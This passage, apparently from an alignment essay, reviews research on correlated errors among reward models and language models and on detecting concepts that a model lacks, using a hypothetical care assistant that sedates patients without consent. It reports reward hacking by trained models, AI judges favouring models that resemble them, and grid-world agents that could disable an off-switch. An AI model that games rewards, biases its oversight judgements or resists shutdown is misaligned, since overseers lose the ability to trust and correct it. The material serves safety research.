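Different seeds didn't prevent all the shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models against the reward models and found five habits that the ensembles failed to stop:

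- The chatbot wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data.
- Summaries became about twice as long.
- Summaries copied passages about twice as long from the original.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
- Those same summaries left out numbers.

The sharp rise in lists appeared with three of the five individual reward models and with the ensemble. So these habits were widespread, but the members didn't all reward them equally.

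Coste and colleagues had been more optimistic about ensembles, but they used artificially generated preferences instead of human ones. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. They argue that training pushes the language model towards responses unlike any in the preference data, and that all the reward models extrapolate to those responses in the same wrong direction.

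These results are clear evidence that the reward models shared errors, but not that they lacked a concept. The preference labels may explain part of the error, since people slightly preferred longer summaries. They don't explain the reward models' preference for lists, which were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. The models may have lacked features that separate a helpful list from an unhelpful one, or had them and given them too little weight, but Eisenstein and colleagues didn't test which.

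### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies also tend to choose the same wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

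At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, so all 15 could have agreed on a wrong answer only on the other 1.6%. Requiring all 15 to agree would therefore have prevented most of the majority's errors, but the group would have given the right answer no more often than its least accurate model.

In a larger and more general study a year earlier, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, they agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate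 models, even if they came from different companies.

Models can agree more often than chance without sharing a flaw. Writers of multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong options tempting. The answer key may also contain mistakes, in which case accurate models will tend to give the same correct answer and the study will count it as a shared error. That could explain some of the extra agreement among the more accurate models.

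Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA that corrects for accuracy, since two models that are usually right will usually agree. It is

(c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is how often the models agree and c_exp is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 65%, if they were independent. If they in fact agree on 75%, their score is about 0.28. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

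Across 130 models, CAPA rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers. Goel and colleagues found only slightly higher similarity on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain the trend. They also had nine language models judge the answers of 39 others without access to the correct answers. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. Goel and colleagues caution that these are correlations, and that showing causation would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

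*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), an older study, suggests that large panels of models rarely agree unanimously on a wrong answer. All 37 models it tested failed on 160 of more than 12,000 questions. They all chose the same wrong option on just one of those, and 36 of the 37 did so on six more. This is reassuring about panels of models with different training, but it is weak evidence about candidates that share one set of features. Exam questions are also a poor test for missing concepts because their writers have already supplied every option.

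### The effective number of independent judges

Afrin and Shihab's formula for judges with correlated errors can be restated as an effective number of independent judges. If n judges have errors with correlation ρ, their average error varies as much as that of m independent judges, where

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ten models and ρ = 0.6, this is 10/6.4, or about 1.6. Adding more models never raises it above 1/ρ, or about 1.7.

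Kim and colleagues' 60% is how often two models agree when both are wrong, so it shouldn't be used as ρ, the correlation between their making mistakes. Suppose each question has three wrong options, and three quarters of mistaken models choose the most tempting one while the rest split equally between the other two. Two mistaken models will then agree about 59% of the time, even if whether one makes a mistake is unrelated to whether the other does, in which case ρ is zero.

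Kim and colleagues estimated a correlation of the right kind in a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They measured each model's error as the difference between its rating and a person's. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65, which would make 20 models equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. This probably exaggerates the overlap, because any mistake by the person shifts all the models' measured errors by the same amount. If the person's mistakes varied as much as each model's, even independent models would show a correlation of 0.5.

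In a simulation, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, roughly the share expected if there were only five or six firms ranking at random. Some of this agreement is legitimate, since a weak applicant should rank low at every firm.

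A low ρ can also be misleading, because it averages over all cases. Suppose ten care assistants make independent errors with variance 1, but in one case in 1,000, where a patient hasn't consented, they also share an error of 11. Then ρ is only about 0.11, and the ten appear equivalent to five independent judges, even though all ten are wrong about that patient.

### How an experiment could separate the causes

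A group of candidates may approve a harmful action because their features don't record the relevant fact, because the features record it but no candidate uses them, or because the people who labelled the data saw no harm in the action. The studies above don't control all three causes, but an experiment could do so by creating each fault deliberately.

Let h be a pretrained image encoder that preserves left and right, and let x̄ be the mirror image of a picture x. Define

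φ(x) = h(x) + h(x̄)

Mirroring the picture only swaps the two terms, so a picture and its mirror image have exactly the same features. This is true erasure, unlike a similarity of 0.95. Now suppose that each picture shows an arrow on an otherwise symmetrical control panel. Opening a valve is worth +1 if the arrow points left and −10 if it points right. Researchers could train 20 candidates, with different random starts, in each of three set-ups:

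- **Missing feature.** The candidates use φ. One training picture in 20 shows a right arrow, and the labels are correct.
- **Unused feature.** The candidates use h, but every training picture shows a left arrow.
- **Shared labels.** The candidates use h. One training picture in 20 shows a right arrow, but people have labelled it +1.

When the feature is missing, well-fitted candidates will value both arrows at about 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, so they will all approve opening the valve. When the labels are wrong, they will all approve it, with a value of about +1. When the feature is unused, they may disagree about right arrows. The share of right-arrow pictures on which at least one candidate objects would measure how much protection varied candidates provide.

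Researchers could then try three repairs separately. A repair succeeds if the candidates approve left arrows and reject right ones.

| Fault | Replace φ with h | Add right arrows, labelled by the same people | Correct the existing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing feature | works | fails | fails |
| Unused feature | no change | works | no change |
| Shared labels | no change | fails | works |

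Adding right arrows to the first set-up fails because, as with sedation, enough bad cases make the candidates reject the good ones too.

Li, Koh and Du's results suggest a fourth set-up, in which the features preserve the arrow's direction but in a form from which small candidates can't extract it. Replacing these features with h would help here too, so that repair alone can't prove that a feature was missing. Researchers would also need to train larger candidates on the old features, using correct labels for both directions. Larger candidates might learn to extract the direction if the features preserve it, but no candidate could recover it from φ.

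## Detecting a missing concept and acting safely without it

Researchers who create a fault on purpose know what is missing, but designers who see only that all the candidates approve a plan can't work it out from the candidates' values. They need evidence from outside the candidates, usually from people who know something about a case that the features don't record.

### Cases with the same features and different labels

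The most direct evidence is a pair of cases that have the same features but that people judge differently. Suppose staff rate ten sedations, all with the features (1, 1), and give nine of them +1 and one −10. No candidate can fit all ten ratings. Their mean is −0.1, and their sample variance is

(9 × 1.1² + 9.9²)/9 = 12.1

This estimates how much intended value varies among patients with those features. Averaging these variances over all descriptions, weighted by how often each description occurs, estimates the irreducible error, which no function of the features can remove.

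Ratings also vary because raters are inconsistent or have different standards. To measure this, two people can rate the same patient with the same information. Half the average squared difference between their ratings estimates the variance that comes from the raters. If that is 0.5, about 11.6 of the variance remains to be explained by facts that the features omit.

The test also shows which feature values the problem affects. If staff rate every agitated, unsedated patient 0, the features are adequate for those patients, and the assistant only needs to stop acting on its own when a plan leads to (1, 1). The variance doesn't identify the missing concept, so someone still has to read the ten records and notice that the patient rated −10 never agreed.

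A neural network's features rarely repeat exactly, so designers would have to compare cases with similar features. The remaining differences in features may then explain part of the difference in ratings. The estimate is more convincing if it stays large as the pairs get closer, but a network can also store an important distinction as a very small difference in features. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid matching cases by training a reward model to predict a spread of scores for each response instead of a single score, with a wide spread being a sign of hidden context.

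Contradictory labels can reveal an omission only if the relevant cases occur in the data. If 1% of sedations lack consent, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing no such case. If staff always check consent, no sample will contain such a case, and the assistant may carry out the first sedation without consent.

The raters must also be able to tell whether the patient consented. If they see only a dashboard showing "calm" and "schedule kept", they will rate patients the same either way, and the variance will be zero. They need a recording of the conversation or the patient's own account, and they have to think consent matters.

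### Completeness scores

Interpretability researchers use a related test to check whether a list of concepts is enough to explain a network's predictions. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, replace part of the network's internal state with scores for the listed concepts. They train a function g to turn those scores back into an internal state, and measure how often the rest of the network then predicts the correct label. The completeness score is

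η = (A_c − A_r)/(A_f − A_r)

where A_c is the best accuracy achievable from the concepts, A_f is the full network's accuracy and A_r is the accuracy of random guessing. With accuracies of 80%, 90% and 50%, the score is 0.75.

Leaving out one concept can reduce the score to zero. In Yeh and colleagues' example, each concept is independently present or absent with equal probability, and the label depends on whether the number present is odd. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can only guess the label. Similarly, a care assistant that recorded a patient's "yes" but not whether the nurse had asked "Do you agree?" or "Do you refuse?" could only guess whether the patient had agreed.

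A score based on the network's own predictions can't show what the network lacks. If the assistant predicts using only "calm" and "schedule kept", those two concepts explain its predictions perfectly, so the score is 1. But Yeh and colleagues point out that one can also compute the score from a dataset's labels, without a network. This version works much like the test for contradictory labels and has the same two limits.

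Like mean squared error, the completeness score can look good even when rare harms are missed. If staff label 99% of the sedations with features (1, 1) "acceptable", always answering "acceptable" for these cases gives a completeness score of (0.99 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.98.

A low score has its own ambiguity, because the search for g may simply have failed. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) removes this difficulty for a single yes-or-no concept c and a yes-or-no predictor h, both coded as +1 or −1. The best accuracy is then

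½ + ½ Σ |E[h | c = ℓ]| P(c = ℓ)

where the sum runs over ℓ = +1 and ℓ = −1. Suppose the concept applies to half the cases. The predictor answers "yes" in 90% of the cases where it applies and "no" in 70% of the others, so the two averages are 0.8 and −0.4. The formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.8, without training anything.

When the score is too low, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) suggests that users label more concepts that might be relevant. They would have to think of consent themselves, because a low score doesn't identify which concepts are missing.

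### Corrections that no hypothesis explains

People also reveal what they care about when they demonstrate a task or correct a robot. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use this to detect when none of a robot's hypotheses is right. Each hypothesis is a list of weights θ on known features. A path x with feature totals Φ(x) then has a cost of θ·Φ(x), and the robot assumes that people choose paths with a probability proportional to

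exp(−β θ·Φ(x))

As in inverse reward design, a higher β describes a more competent person, and a β of zero describes someone who acts at random. Most methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues infer it together with the weights θ. They keep θ at length 1 because doubling θ and halving β would otherwise leave the predicted behaviour unchanged. If a demonstration makes sense under some weights, those weights get a high β. If it looks careless under all weights, they all get a low β, and the robot can conclude that its features don't explain what the person wants.

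In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop. When people had to avoid the laptop, β was high for the correct weights θ in ten of the 12 demonstrations. When they had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which none of the features measured, β was low for every θ.

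This method can work even when two actions lead to identical features. Suppose a nurse always asks before sedating, although asking lowers the score by 0.1 under every candidate the assistant has. Each candidate then predicts that she will ask with probability 1/(1 + e^(0.1β)), which is never more than a half. If she asks 20 times in a row, the best-fitting β is zero under every candidate, and even then the probability of her behaviour is only about one in a million. The assistant can tell from this that none of its candidates explains her behaviour, though it can't tell why she asks.

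For physical corrections, Bobu and colleagues needed a faster estimate. They compare the person's push, u, with the smallest push, u*, that would have produced the same features, and set

β ∝ 1/(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)

If someone twists the cup upright and the robot only has a feature for height, most of the person's effort looks wasted, so β is low. In a study with 12 participants, robots that estimated β made significantly smaller errors than robots with a fixed β when the relevant feature was missing, but there was no significant difference when it was present.

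The main weakness is that a known feature may explain the person's behaviour by coincidence. When people started from a different position, some of the paths that kept the cup away from their bodies also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that they cared about the laptop. Adding more features makes such false explanations more likely. Bobu and colleagues expect that robots with richer sets of hypotheses will need much more human input to rule out every hypothesis.

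When a robot can't explain a correction, Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could stop and ask, or ignore the correction and carry on. Ignoring the correction prevents the robot from learning the wrong lesson about the features it knows, but it would be a terrible policy for the care assistant. If a nurse interrupted a sedation because the patient hadn't agreed, the assistant couldn't explain the correction and would ignore it.

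### Teaching the robot a new feature

A follow-up study by Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, adds a way to learn the missing feature. When β falls below a threshold, the robot asks for "feature traces". To teach it about distance from a laptop, for example, a person starts with the arm directly above the laptop and moves it steadily away. Each position should score higher on the new feature than every later one, so a trace with 31 positions gives 465 comparisons. The robot uses these to train a small neural network that becomes the new feature. It then uses the correction it couldn't explain to set the feature's weight.

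On a real robot arm, an expert could teach simple features, such as height above the table, with just four traces. When one relevant feature was missing, teaching it this way gave a more accurate reward than training a network directly on demonstrations, even when novices taught the feature in a simulator and the network learned from an expert's demonstrations on the physical robot. But when the robot had to build a whole reward from several features taught by novices, the method had no reliable advantage. All 12 novices had technical backgrounds. The experimenters also told them which feature to teach, so the study didn't test whether people can identify a missing feature themselves.

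The new feature can only use information that the robot already receives. In these experiments, the robot received 27 numbers giving the positions of its joints and nearby objects, plus the orientation of its hand. Distance from the laptop could be computed from those numbers, but the robot hadn't been using it. A care assistant with a microphone might learn about consent in a similar way, but one whose inputs contain no information about consent could not. Consent would also be awkward to demonstrate as a steadily decreasing value, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that abstract features and sharp constraints are difficult to teach with traces.

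### Training candidates to disagree

If the features preserve a distinction but no candidate uses it, designers can search for more varied candidates. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) do this with DivDis, a method that trains a network with one shared backbone, which computes features, and several heads, which each turn those features into a prediction. Every head has to fit the labelled data, and training also pushes the heads' predictions on a second, unlabelled dataset towards statistical independence.

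Lee and colleagues use independence because a head could disagree with another every time by giving the opposite answer, while still relying on the same features. In their example, all the labelled cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand. One head may learn to recognise the animal and another the background, so they give different answers for a cow in the desert. The designers then label a few of the pictures on which the heads differ most, and keep the head that gets the most right. In tests where a misleading feature matched the label perfectly in training, DivDis with four new labels did better than two other methods with 128.

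This is a good remedy for the assistant whose training data contained a signed consent form for every sedation. On unlabelled cases without forms, one head's output might depend on the form while another's does not, and staff could settle which head is right by answering a single question. But the unlabelled data have to include such cases. The heads may also disagree about irrelevant details, such as the colour of the form, which would mean asking staff more questions.

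If the designers freeze the backbone, the candidate heads all use the same feature map, so none of them can recover a distinction that the map erases. Training the backbone along with the heads could restore the distinction if the input contains it. If the input doesn't, training the heads to differ more won't help.

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, has worked on a broader version of this problem that he calls concept extrapolation. A system learns a concept in one setting, then meets situations where features that used to occur together no longer do. Armstrong proposes that the system generate several ways of extending the concept and ask, or act cautiously, where they differ. If each extension is a function of the old features, concept extrapolation has the same limit as DivDis with a frozen backbone. It can help with consent only if something the system represents stops coinciding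 with consent in the new setting.

Designers could also add a candidate from a model trained on different data. A model from a hospital where patients often refuse treatment is more likely to represent refusal than a larger model trained on the original ward. The hospital model would also need access to the conversation with the current patient. Designers can check whether a model represents consent by showing it pairs of cases that differ only in consent, but to build that test they must already suspect that the model lacks the concept.

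### Leaving room for an unknown hypothesis

A Bayesian system can allow for missing hypotheses by including a "catch-all" hypothesis, which is true if none of the seriously proposed hypotheses is. The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed this idea, and Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed it into what they call open-minded Bayesianism. *Bayesian learning* (De Heide, 2021) describes and analyses their approach.

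In one version, the catch-all has a prior probability τ, and x(E) is the probability it gives to evidence E. The probability of a listed hypothesis H_i after seeing E is

P(H_i | E) = P(H_i)H_i(E) / (Σ P(H_j)H_j(E) + τx(E))

where H_i(E) is the probability that H_i gives to E. When somebody proposes a new hypothesis, it takes some of its prior probability from τ. But τ and x(E) are only symbols, so the formula doesn't produce a number. Another version leaves them out and calculates every probability on the assumption that the current list is complete.

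The catch-all hypothesis, "something else is true", is hard to use in decisions because it doesn't imply that any particular plan is harmful. Suppose the assistant gives it a 10% probability and assumes that under it any action might be worth −10, while doing nothing is worth 0. Sedation, which is worth 1 under candidate c, then has an expected value of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the assistant does nothing. But it would also reject every other action worth less than about 1.1, including bringing the patient a glass of water. If it assumes instead that doing nothing could be just as bad, the penalty cancels out and it sedates the patient without asking.

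The catch-all also doesn't generate the missing hypothesis. Wenmackers and Romeijn assume that new hypotheses come from outside. A Bayesian system will almost surely converge on the truth if its initial list of hypotheses includes it, but De Heide shows that convergence can fail under their method when the true hypothesis is added later, because an endless series of newer hypotheses may each fit the past data too closely. Her remedy is to have each new hypothesis assign the old data the same probability that the system had given it, so that the hypothesis gets no credit for explaining that data. This would protect a correct hypothesis about consent after someone had proposed it, but the assistant would still need a feature to apply it to individual patients.

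### Asking by default and staying near familiar behaviour

The simplest rule that doesn't need a correct candidate is to ask a person before every action, so that the decision to ask doesn't depend on the features. The main drawback is time, since checking 500 plans a week at two minutes each would take nearly 17 hours. People who approve hundreds of harmless plans may also stop reading them carefully.

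When the assistant asks for approval, its question can leave out the problem. If it describes its plan as "the patient will be calm and staff will keep to the schedule", a nurse may approve it without realising that nobody has asked the patient. The nurse needs to see the recording or speak to the patient. If the designers save time by having the assistant ask only about unusual plans, they need a measure of what is unusual, and a measure based on the same features will miss sedation without consent.

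Staying near familiar behaviour has a similar weakness. Arbital suggests drawing a narrower boundary around the approved training cases than the simplest concept would. One way is to generate random examples of the learned concept and train a second system to tell them from the real cases. If the second system succeeds, the approved cases have something in common that the concept has missed. But if both systems use only "calm" and "schedule kept", they can't distinguish sedation with consent from sedation without it.

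The rule works better if it applies to the assistant's actions as well as their results. On a ward where staff always ask first, sedating without asking is an unfamiliar sequence of actions, even though its results have familiar features. The assistant could avoid that sequence without having a concept of consent, though it might still ask and then ignore a refusal. Designers could instead leave sedation entirely to staff. Either way, the assistant would give up new methods that might be better for patients, and any bad habits in its training data would count as familiar.

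### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a more ambitious rule, attainable utility preservation. The agent pursues its stated goal but pays a penalty for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals, called auxiliary goals. Let Q_i(s, a) be the total future reward the agent could get for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty for a is

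Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

where ∅ means doing nothing. The agent divides this by a scaling factor, multiplies it by a weight λ and subtracts it from its ordinary reward. Increases count as well as decreases, because an agent that avoids being switched off makes itself better able to pursue nearly any goal.

Turner and colleagues tested the rule in five small grid worlds, using auxiliary goals that gave each state a random reward between 0 and 1. In one world, the shortest path to the target would push a crate into a corner, where the agent could never retrieve it. An ordinary agent took that path, while an agent with the penalty went around. The agent that could plan ahead got the best possible result in all five worlds, including one that tested whether it would disable its own off-switch. As few as five random goals were enough in the crate world. Turner and colleagues argue that this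 works because an agent that can achieve one goal tends to be able to achieve many others, including the one the designers wanted but failed to specify.

The auxiliary goals don't have to include the correct goal, but their rewards do have to reflect the change. Here they were functions of a state that included the crate's position. For the care assistant, they would be random functions of "calm" and "schedule kept". Suppose one of them gives a reward of 0.7 when the patient is calm and the schedule is kept, and 0.2 when the patient is agitated and the schedule is kept. Sedating an agitated patient then changes this reward by 0.5, whether or not the patient agreed. So the penalty can't make the assistant prefer asking first, though it may discourage sedation in general.

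Even with better features, the rule might miss some harms. Nobody can undo having sedated a patient without consent, but the sedation usually wears off and leaves the assistant as able to pursue its other goals as before. Attainable utility preservation is better suited to damage that removes options, such as breaking equipment. A broken machine can reduce the agent's ability to achieve many goals it can represent, even if the agent has no concept of what the machine is for.

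The penalty can also stop the agent from doing its job. In the grid worlds, reaching the target earned a reward of 1 but ended the episode, which made every auxiliary goal unattainable, so the agent's net reward was 1 − λ. The agent never finished the task when λ was above 1, and it went back to pushing the crate into the corner when λ was too low. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. But the care assistant could start sedating patients without asking at the same λ that makes it useful, so its designers would need some other way to notice sedation without consent.
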